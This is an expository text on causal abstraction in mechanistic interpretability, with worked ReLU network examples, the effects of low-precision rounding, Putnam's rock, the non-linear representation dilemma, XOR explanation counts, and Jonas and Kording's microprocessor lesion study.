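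The definition comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which uses a medical example to show what it rules out. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on the disease. One diet can raise the total through LDL and another can raise it by the same amount through HDL, so setting total cholesterol to a given level has no definite effect. Total cholesterol, though easy to measure, therefore cannot be a variable in a causal model of heart disease.

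Rubenstein and colleagues also place two conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, which rules out changes to H that nobody could produce by changing L. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, their translations must be related in the same way. A transformation that is exact for one set of interventions may not be exact for a larger set.

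In *constructive abstraction*, the variety most useful for networks, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups don't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none. Each group has a map that turns its values into a value of the high-level variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) credits Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, among others, with introducing this notion explicitly in 2019, although the idea is older.

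### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard show that the pair-matching algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a small network with hand-picked weights. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero.

The neurons in the first hidden layer compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, and ReLU turns negative results into 0. If the shapes are equal, the first two neurons are both 0. If the shapes differ, one of these neurons is 1 and the other is 0. Their sum, p, is therefore 0 for equal shapes and 1 for unequal ones. The sum of the other two neurons, q, does the same for the faces.

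The second hidden layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q, again with negative results set to zero. The output neuron multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and adds them up, so the output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}\left(|p-q| - 0.99\,p - 0.99\,q\right)$$

An output of 0 means "match", and a positive output means "no match".

To compare the network with the algorithm, we pair each input with one of the A variables and the output with C. B₁ corresponds to the first two neurons of the first hidden layer and is 1 when they are equal. B₂ corresponds to the other two in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

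On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the network and the algorithm both output "no match". If the two correspond, patching the neurons for B₁ should have the same effect as changing B₁ in the algorithm, and likewise for B₂.

| Intervention on the run with input (1, 0, 1, 1) | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no match |
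| Shape neurons patched from an equal pair | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | match |
| Face neurons patched from an unequal pair | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | match |

The two agree in every row. We can check every possible patch in this network because p and q can only be 0 or 1. The one remaining case, equal shapes with unequal faces, also gives 0.01.

The agreement depends on which interventions we allow. Suppose we set both shape neurons to 1 while the faces are equal. The neurons are equal, so B₁ should be 1 and the answer should be "match". But p is 2, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network answers "no match". No input produces this state, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive, so the mismatch doesn't refute the claim that the network implements the algorithm. Constructive abstraction covers only hidden states that occur, and the map for B₁ has to leave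 the others undefined.

Researchers cannot check every patch in a trained language model, so they sample patches and report the share on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this score interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used patching to test two networks they had trained to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". One was based on the language model BERT and got 88% of the test cases right, and a simpler one got 46%. They found that the BERT network partly followed the logical algorithm behind the correct answers, but they found no sign of that algorithm in the simpler network.

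### The same network in fewer bits

So far the pair-matching network has used exact arithmetic. On a chip, neither BF16 nor the 8-bit format E4M3 can store the weight 0.99 exactly. Between ½ and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so 0.99 rounds to 253/256. In E4M3 they are 1/16 apart, so 0.99 rounds to 1. All the other weights and inputs are 0, 1 or −1, which both formats store exactly.

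| Arithmetic | 0.99 becomes | Output when exactly one pair is equal | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.99 | 0.01 | no match |
| BF16 | 0.98828125 | 0.01171875 | no match |
| E4M3 | 1 | 0 | match |

In BF16, the output is 17% too large, but the answer is right for every input and every patch in the allowed set, so the network still implements the algorithm. In E4M3, the output is |p − q| − p − q, which is never positive, so the network always returns "match". This result is wrong for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, including (1, 0, 1, 1), and the interchange intervention accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

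The first hidden layer works perfectly even in E4M3, but patching its neurons no longer changes the answer. A researcher who only checked whether those neurons correlate with the equality of the shapes would find a perfect correlation and might conclude that the algorithm was intact. Geiger, Lu and colleagues make the same criticism of probes, small models trained to read information out of a network's activations, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

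It would be wrong to conclude that BF16 is safe and E4M3 is not. With inputs of 0 and 1, any weight from 0 up to but not including 1 would give correct answers in place of 0.99. Rounding is fatal only if it takes the weight all the way to 1. A designer who had chosen 0.9 would have had no trouble in E4M3, where it becomes 0.875, while one who had chosen 0.999 would have had the same failure in BF16. (The value close to 1 has a purpose in the larger version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, in which each object is a pair of numbers. Two unequal pairs can then differ by different amounts and should still match.)

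This is also a hand-built network, and the result depends on a margin of 0.01. The example proves that rounding can destroy an algorithm while leaving the parts that represent its variables intact, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

### When a variable is a direction

Matching groups of neurons to variables worked because someone designed the network that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the pair-matching task, researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but did find the variables after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

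Such a rotation is a *translation*, a one-to-one change of variables that loses no information. In the earlier example with h = (3, 1), the "Marta" feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the perpendicular direction is (−0.8, 0.6). In these new coordinates, h is (2.6, −1.8), and the first coordinate alone gives the feature's strength. To remove the feature, we set the first coordinate to 0 and keep the second, which changes h to (1.44, −1.08) in the original coordinates.

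In the original coordinates, this isn't a hard intervention, because the new values depend on the old ones and no fixed pair can be written into the network. For example, when h = (1, 2), removing the feature gives (−0.32, 0.24). Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a broader class of operations, *interventionals*, which can change a variable's mechanism in any way, including ways that depend on the old mechanism. They require the chosen set of interventionals to behave as hard interventions do. For instance, changing two different variables must have the same result in either order.

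Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an *abstraction-under-translation* of the system, meaning that it is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation. They are inclined to accept this condition as sufficient too.

The condition is permissive, as one of the paper's own examples shows. In it, an electronic circuit computes the answer to the pair-matching task in a single step and stores it in D₂. The circuit also compares the shapes and stores the result in D₁, but nothing else uses D₁. It doesn't store B₂ separately, but we can recover B₂ by comparing D₁ and D₂, which are equal exactly when the faces are equal. This defines a legitimate translation, so the circuit meets the condition, even though setting B₁ to 1 means both fixing D₁ at 1 and rewiring D₂ to compare only the faces.

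Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that one might not want to call this the same method. They argue that it counts as an implementation but may be a poor explanation, because good explanations help predict what a system will do on new inputs. The problem gets much worse if any translation is allowed, because nearly every network then implements every algorithm that has the same behaviour.

Constructive abstraction is enough to link a chip to the network it runs. Engineers chose how bits encode numbers, so we know which bits to group and how each group maps to a number.

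### From the chip to the algorithm

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations compose. Let L be a model of the chip, N the network and H the algorithm. Suppose τ₁ and ω₁ translate from the chip to the network, and τ₂ and ω₂ from the network to the algorithm. For an intervention i on the chip,

$$\tau_2(\tau_1(\text{Run}(L_i))) = \tau_2(\text{Run}(N_{\omega_1(i)})) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega_2(\omega_1(i))})$$

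The first equality holds because the chip implements the network, and the second because the network implements the algorithm. Therefore, a researcher who has established both links doesn't need to compare the algorithm with the chip directly.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a lower-level example, in which the detailed model describes hardware operating on bits and the simpler one describes assembly code (machine instructions in readable form). They also show that one can break any constructive mapping into three steps: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Mapping a chip's voltages to a neuron's activation uses all three. We drop the carries inside the adders and the running totals of unfinished dot products. We merge each range of voltages into one bit value, 0 or 1, and then merge sixteen bits into one BF16 number.

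The two links only compose if both involve the same network. In the E4M3 example, the chip correctly runs a network whose last weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, but the algorithm is an abstraction of a network whose last weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. Both claims are true, yet the chip doesn't implement the algorithm. The network model has to include the rounding that the chip performs.

The interventions have to match as well. In BF16, an activation of 1 is stored as 0 01111111 0000000. Flipping the leftmost exponent bit changes the activation to infinity, one of the format's special cases. A network model that includes these cases can represent the change, but the pair-matching algorithm can't, because no value of B₁ corresponds to an infinite activation. The composed mapping therefore leaves out this bit flip.

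The opposite problem arises with FlashAttention, which never stores the attention pattern. If the network model has a variable for the pattern, no change to the chip's stored bits corresponds to setting that variable. A chip running FlashAttention can still implement a network model that goes straight from queries, keys and values to the head's output. The same chip with the same weights can also implement the more detailed model if it runs the basic kernel, which stores the pattern. An explanation of induction that treats the attention weight on "Vidal" as a variable to set is therefore easier to connect to the basic kernel than to FlashAttention.

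Finally, the proof covers only exact transformations. A chip can approximately implement a network that approximately implements an algorithm, yet fail to approximately implement the algorithm itself. For example, rounding 0.99 to 1 is an error of about 1%, well within what E4M3 normally introduces. It changes the output by only 0.01 but reverses the answer on half of all inputs. A bound on the numerical error is therefore useful only if we also know something about how close the network is to changing its answer.

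### Variables at a place and a time

Each variable in these models has one value per run, but a chip component such as a multiplier produces a new result at every tick. The variables therefore have to be events, such as the output of a particular multiplier at a particular tick, rather than the components themselves.

Computer scientists already treat simpler machines this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard model a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with a separate variable for each tape cell at each time. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues model bubble sort, a method that sorts a list in repeated passes, with a variable for each position in the list on each pass, even though a program could keep the whole list in the same memory cells throughout.

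Suppose the pair-matching network runs on a tiny chip with one multiplier. The chip needs 36 ticks, one for each of the network's 16 + 16 + 4 = 36 weights. It computes the first hidden neuron in ticks 1 to 4, starting with x₁ × 1, and the output in ticks 33 to 36.

We can compare three changes. In the first, a researcher sets the first hidden neuron to 0. In the second, the multiplier wrongly returns 0 at tick 1 only. In the third, it wrongly returns 0 at every tick.

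| Change | Answer for (1, 0, 1, 1) | Answer for (0, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | no match | no match |
| First hidden neuron set to 0 | match | no match |
| Multiplier returns 0 at tick 1 | match | no match |
| Multiplier returns 0 at every tick | match | match |

The fault at tick 1 has the same effect as setting the neuron to 0 for all sixteen inputs. Without the product x₁ × 1, the neuron's total can only be 0 or −1, and ReLU turns both into 0. The permanent fault has a different effect because it disables every neuron in the network. A researcher who treated the multiplier as the physical counterpart of one neuron and broke it to find out what the neuron does would get the wrong answer for (0, 1, 1, 1).

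Whether flipping a bit in memory changes an activation depends on when the flip happens. If an engineer flips one of an activation's sixteen bits before anything reads it, the flip changes the activation. If the flip comes after half of the multiprocessors have loaded their copies, some later calculations use the old value and others use the new one, an effect that no single value of the activation could produce. If it comes after the last read, the activation is unaffected, and if the software has already reused the address, the flip changes a different value.

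The map from the chip to the network depends on both the program and the chip's design, and it can change between runs even when the output is identical.

### Describing the chip in the first place

Causal abstraction relates one causal model to another, but a chip is a physical object, so applying the definition requires first choosing a causal model of the chip. One model might have a variable for the voltage on every wire at every instant. Another might have a variable for the output of every logic gate at every clock tick. Engineers can derive this second model from the chip's netlist, the complete list of its components and the wires between them. A third might describe only what each instruction does to memory.

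Rubenstein and colleagues call a model "rooted in reality" if its interventions correspond to things one could physically do. In a gate-level model, setting a bit to 1 might correspond to forcing a wire to a high voltage at a certain tick. Every high-level intervention has at least one low-level counterpart, so if the model of the chip is rooted in reality, the model of the network is too, and therefore so is the algorithm.

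Nobody can establish that a chip implements an algorithm by reasoning about models alone, because even the lowest-level model may not match the chip. A gate-level model normally assumes that a gate affects others only through the wires in the netlist. If interference between two neighbouring wires lets one bit affect another, the model will wrongly predict what happens on the chip when someone changes the first bit. This can happen even when the equations linking that model to the network and the algorithm all hold.

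## Why several algorithms can fit the same network

Causal abstraction lets us check a proposed mapping between a network and an algorithm, but someone has to propose the mapping first. If we allow almost any mapping, it is easy to find one that passes. Philosophers encountered this problem before interpretability researchers did, when they debated whether even a rock could be mapped onto any computation.

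### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a simple abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992, arguing, as Shagrir recounts, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If they are right, having a mind can't just be a matter of running the right program, because rocks and walls run it too.

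Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates Putnam's construction with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. We watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so we can assume that its complete physical state never repeats. Let s₁ be the set of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. Now define a as "the rock is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "the rock is in s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. To match any other automaton, we only need to label the seven minutes differently.

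Chalmers objects that this matches a single run of the automaton. To implement a rule, a system has to be such that it would follow the rule in other circumstances too. If someone had put a lamp next to the rock at 12:03, its later states might not have been in any of the seven sets. Most automata also have states that don't come up in a particular run, and Putnam's mapping has no entry for those. (The chip that plays back a recording, in the previous section, has much the same defect.)

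But Chalmers shows that requiring the right counterfactuals isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). We use dial position 1 for a run that starts in state A, position 2 for a run that starts in a state the first run missed, and so on until the runs cover every state. The object would then make the right transition from every state, so it implements every automaton that takes no input.

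A machine's next state can depend on its input, but a memory that records every input still lets us match a physical system's states to the machine's. Chalmers imagines a simple device that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and a machine that works out whether the number is prime before outputting zero either way. If we add a dial and an input memory to the simple device, it counts as an implementation of the prime tester, because its record of inputs determines which state the prime tester would be in.

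Chalmers's solution is to require internal structure. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of components, and an implementation must keep each component in its own physical region. The regions must be able to vary independently, and the automaton's transition rule must hold for every combination of their values. Twenty components with two values each have 1,048,576 combinations, and each combination must lead all twenty regions to the correct next values. Chalmers expects very few physical systems to meet these requirements for a complex automaton.

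Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a reply to Chalmers, disputes that what a system would have done on other inputs should matter. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin: it is hard to believe that cutting a connection that is idle at the moment could change what the system is experiencing. That worry is about consciousness, but in interpretability counterfactuals clearly count, because most of what we want to know is what a network would do on other inputs.

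### Any algorithm, if the mapping is free enough

Constructive abstraction has the separate parts that Chalmers asks for, since each variable gets its own group of neurons. Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate neurons, however, so researchers usually translate the activations into new coordinates first. This reopens the problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any one-to-one function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

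- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The result covers interventions that patch in values from other runs, the kind researchers mostly use. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider it a stronger version of Putnam's argument because the mapping here also matches the effects of interventions.

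The pair-matching task from the previous section shows how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the task with a hidden layer of three neurons, and all 16 inputs produce different activations in that layer. We translate the three activations into three new coordinates, each of which has a different value for every input and so identifies the input by itself. We can then look up B₁ (whether the shapes are equal) from the first coordinate, even if the network never compares the shapes. We can look up B₂ from the second in the same way, and the third is the spare one.

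Suppose we patch B₁, taking the first coordinate from a run on another input. The labels may then disagree. For example, the first coordinate could be the label of input 5 while the other two are labels of input 9. No ordinary run produces this combination, so we haven't yet chosen which activations it translates back into. We can pick any unused activations from which the rest of the network outputs the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of labels, and 16 of them belong to ordinary runs. Once we have chosen activations for the other 4,080, one at a time, every patch has the right effect.

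In this construction, the person who fills in the table carries out the algorithm. The network provides only a label for each input and a way to produce each answer.

The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built pair-matching network, because its first hidden layer gives the same activations for two circles as for two squares. No translation of that layer can recover which shape the network saw, so an algorithm that still needs the shape at that point won't fit. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs apart, but their proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers. On a chip, one BF16 coordinate can take at most 65,536 values, so it can't distinguish more inputs than that. This limit blocks the construction that uses one coordinate per variable, but it does little to stop several algorithms from fitting, since ten coordinates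 together have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations.

### What happened when researchers searched for such mappings

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings so that patches would have the effects the algorithm predicts, then scored them on patches held back from training. They compared groups of neurons, linear mappings that rotate or reflect the activations, and non-linear mappings that were themselves neural networks that can run in reverse.

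The first experiments used the pair-matching task, in a version where every object is a list of four numbers. With linear mappings, the algorithm that compares both pairs fitted the trained networks much worse in the third hidden layer than in the first two. With non-linear mappings, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network makes its comparisons. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex mappings agreed with the algorithm on more than 80% of patches in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

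The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single later step. It stayed near 50% with all three kinds of mapping. The non-linear mapping got above 99% on its training patches when there were only 1,000 of them, but never above 55% when there were 1.28 million. The information is evidently there, but this mapping network was probably too small to memorise such a large table. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the experiments to show that the mappings in the theorem are strikingly hard to find. That is true for this algorithm, but mappings for the others were found with little difficulty.

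Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Marta and Jonas found a coin. Jonas gave it to", which should continue with "Marta". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Models with 160 and 410 million weights learn this task, but those with 31 and 70 million never do. Yet with non-linear mappings, the algorithm fitted models of all four sizes on 100% of patches before they were trained. A network with random weights can't be following this algorithm in any useful sense, so the mapping must have learned to do the task itself.

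The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each state that two objects are equal. One algorithm computes the two "and" terms and then combines them. Another uses the equivalent formula "Q and (P or R)". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the intermediate variables of the first algorithm in their second layer, and others to hold those of the second algorithm. They then tested whether each algorithm fit each network.

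| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Linear mappings | Non-linear mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | the same | perfect fit | almost perfect fit |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Q and (P or R) | about 75% | almost perfect fit |
| Q and (P or R) | the same | perfect fit | perfect fit |
| Q and (P or R) | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 65% | perfect fit |

The linear mappings identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear ones couldn't tell the two apart.

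### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

Simple mappings don't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough that they could test the possible explanations by brute force. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Two algorithms can fit the same runs of an even smaller network. It has two hidden neurons, and any positive output counts as 1.

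| Inputs | First neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | Second neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output, first − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can read the first neuron as "at least one input is 1" and the second as "both are 1", so that the output means "at least one but not both". We can also read the first neuron as already computing XOR, with 1 for yes and 0 or 2 for no, so that the output repeats its answer. Both readings are right for all four inputs, but we can tell them apart by patching the first neuron. If we run the network on (0, 0) but set that neuron to 2, its value for (1, 1), the output is 2. This fits the first reading, which predicts a positive output, but not the second, which predicts 0.

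Méloux and colleagues followed two common research strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits by deleting every possible set of neurons and connections and keeping what remained if it still computed XOR without error. They found 85 circuits. For each one, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, or 45,543 in total. In the second strategy, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that passed every patching test. They tried by hand only two of the 56 algorithms that their method generates for XOR at a comparable depth. Both passed. After discarding mappings that were only narrower versions of others, they still had 159 perfect mappings across the two algorithms.

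These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and some circuits may differ mainly by a connection that has little effect. Still, two different algorithms passed every patching test, which is striking.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping under the strategy that starts with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though the effect levelled off at about four gates. Large language models are much bigger than these networks but also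 perform far more tasks per neuron, so it is hard to guess which effect would dominate.

One larger test used a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. The earlier layers were too big to search, but keeping them whole and combining them with any of the 3,209 gives a circuit for the complete network, so it has at least that many.

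### Restricting the mapping

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings. This blocks the proof of the theorem, which relies on filling in a table that a linear mapping doesn't have. Once we choose the directions that represent the variables, those directions determine the result of every patch. The experiment with known algorithms also supports this remedy, as do results from the 410-million-weight Pythia model. In that model, linear mappings fitted better roughly as the model's own ability improved, while large non-linear mappings fitted almost perfectly throughout training.

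However, some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that memorise a sequence by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. They know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but a researcher who tries only linear mappings is unlikely to find one. Linear mappings aren't always simple, either. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, and Sutter and colleagues note that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so these mappings may also have learned part of the task. And the 159 mappings for XOR used nothing more complex than groups of neurons. Allowing only linear mappings therefore rules out some algorithms, but several may still fit.

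Another option is to allow any mapping but penalise complicated ones. This is sensible in principle, because a complicated mapping can do computation that the network should be doing itself. In the Pythia experiments, simpler mappings became sufficient as training went on. But nobody has a principled way to weigh a better fit against a more complex mapping, and researchers who study probes argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it. Méloux and colleagues also report that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their networks. It would also be odd to reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron.

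I find the third reply the most convincing: a mapping should work on cases unlike those used to fit it.

Scoring well on held-back patches isn't enough for this, because the non-linear mappings that fitted both algorithms also scored well on them. The test cases have to differ in kind from the training cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with entirely different names, the mappings no longer fitted the untrained 410-million-weight model perfectly. On the trained model, non-linear mappings still fitted perfectly and linear ones reasonably well.

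This is also why Geiger, Harding and Icard think an implementation that depends on a contrived mapping is a poor explanation. If a child solves the pair-matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect the child to solve it with shapes and arrows too. A contrived mapping would give us no reason to expect this.

Prediction can't always single out one explanation, though. XOR has only four inputs, so apart from noise there are no new cases on which its 45,543 explanations could disagree. Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that a unique explanation isn't necessary. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Having several explanations is fine for someone who only wants to control a network's output, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know which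 procedure the network follows.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask only whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their method, Congruity, approximates this by making altered copies of each network. The alterations affect only components outside the circuit for the task, so a copy should keep the original's interpretation. The method then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own copy or to those of the other network, where similarity means that a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. With two comparisons per round, one for each network, the score after n rounds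 is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where s is the number of comparisons that the network's own copy wins. If the two networks share an interpretation, the copy should win about half the time, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If the copy always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

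The next test compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of predicting who receives an object. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This gap is encouraging, although differences in the families' training data and architecture might account for part of it.

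If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers can study the small one and apply what they find to the large one. But to use the method, they first have to identify which components lie outside the circuit, which is part of the usual analysis. The method's measure of similarity also assumes that linear transformations are the right ones to allow. And researchers can't use the method to choose between rival explanations of the small model, because all of them would carry over to the large one.

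### Why the hardware link has less of this problem

Linking the network to the chip also depends on a mapping, and again more than one is possible. For example, the sixteen bits that represent 3 in BF16 represent 2.125 in FP16. But the program specifies the format of every array, and BF16 was defined before the program ran, so nobody chooses between these readings by checking which explains the run more neatly.

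The wrong reading also fails almost immediately. When a BF16 multiplier squares this number, it produces the bits for 9. Read as FP16, those bits are about 2.53, but the square of 2.125 is about 4.52. Keeping the FP16 reading would require a special rule for this multiplication, then another for the next one, and soon a table like Putnam's.

The documented mapping has no such table. One formula covers all ordinary BF16 numbers in every layer of every model, including models conceived after the format was defined. Memory addresses change from run to run, but the software keeps track of where each array is and how its numbers are arranged. Kernel fusion complicates this, so tracing a value can take effort. Even then, the engineer looks up the mapping rather than adjusting it until the results come out right.

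Engineers can treat a mismatch on the chip as a defect, but a researcher whose patch has the wrong effect can try another mapping between the network and the algorithm. Nearly all the ambiguity in a claim that a chip implements induction therefore comes from the step between the network and the algorithm.

However, the advantage depends on having the documentation. Someone with only voltage recordings from an unfamiliar chip would also have to infer what the voltages represent, and would face the problem of rival mappings at both links.

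## What recordings from a processor reveal about its program

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much voltage recordings alone can reveal about a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors during the first ten seconds of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and applied standard neuroscience methods to the results. The games ran without player input because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

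The researchers hoped to recover what a computer science student could describe. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates.

The 6502 processor has the same transistors and wires whichever game it runs, and the game is a list of instructions in memory. Similarly, a language model's weights are data that a GPU loads. A transistor in the 6502 is therefore more like a transistor in a GPU than like an attention head, whose weights are part of the learned algorithm.

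### Breaking one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing each transistor's input high, one transistor at a time, which kept that transistor on for the whole run. Each time, they checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
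|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The 1,565 transistors with no effect may still be necessary. Some may serve instructions that none of the games uses before its first frame, and others may normally be on at that stage.

The 186 transistors that each stop only one game when forced on are easier to misinterpret. Forcing one of them on may stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games. That result is correct, but it doesn't make the transistor specific to Donkey Kong, because transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use.

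Suppose a transistor helps the adder carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, and forcing it on suppresses this carry. The chip still adds 3 and 4 correctly, but it computes 15 + 1 as 0. If only Donkey Kong needs such a carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails. With slightly different starting numbers it might run, and a fourth game might fail too. In a reply quoted in NOI Group's *Ed Yong in The Atlantic*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming similarly argued that if a radio whistles after someone removes a part, that doesn't mean the part was there to stop it whistling.

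The equivalent in interpretability is ablation, which means deleting a component or overwriting its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that patched each MLP in a sound-classifying network to find which ones were responsible for the answer "vacuum cleaner". Calling one of them the vacuum-cleaner module would repeat the Donkey Kong mistake unless further tests showed that it does nothing else.

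Still, a good patching experiment supports stronger conclusions than the transistor experiment. Researchers can patch between two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as "Marta Vidal" and "Jonas Vidal", whereas the three games differ in many. A transistor that is stuck on also affects every operation that uses it, like the broken multiplier in the pair-matching example. But ablation is in one way harder to interpret in a language model than in a processor, because the model can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so a component may matter even if removing it has no effect.

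The effect of changing a transistor's state also depends on when it is changed. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, changed the state of one 6502 transistor at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. One transistor with an indirect link to the clock affected many others at one moment but few or hardly any at two earlier moments, so no fixed list of the transistors it affects would be right throughout the run.

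### What a transistor responds to

A tuning curve shows how a nerve cell's firing rate depends on a property of the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors had strong, clear curves, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness. They probably switch more often at certain stages of the game, when the screen is also brighter or darker.

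Interpretability researchers take a similar risk when they label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated version of this labeling. A program measures a feature's activation on 50,000 text fragments and shows GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments that activate the feature most. GPT-4 proposes an explanation, which a second model uses to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, half of them chosen at random.

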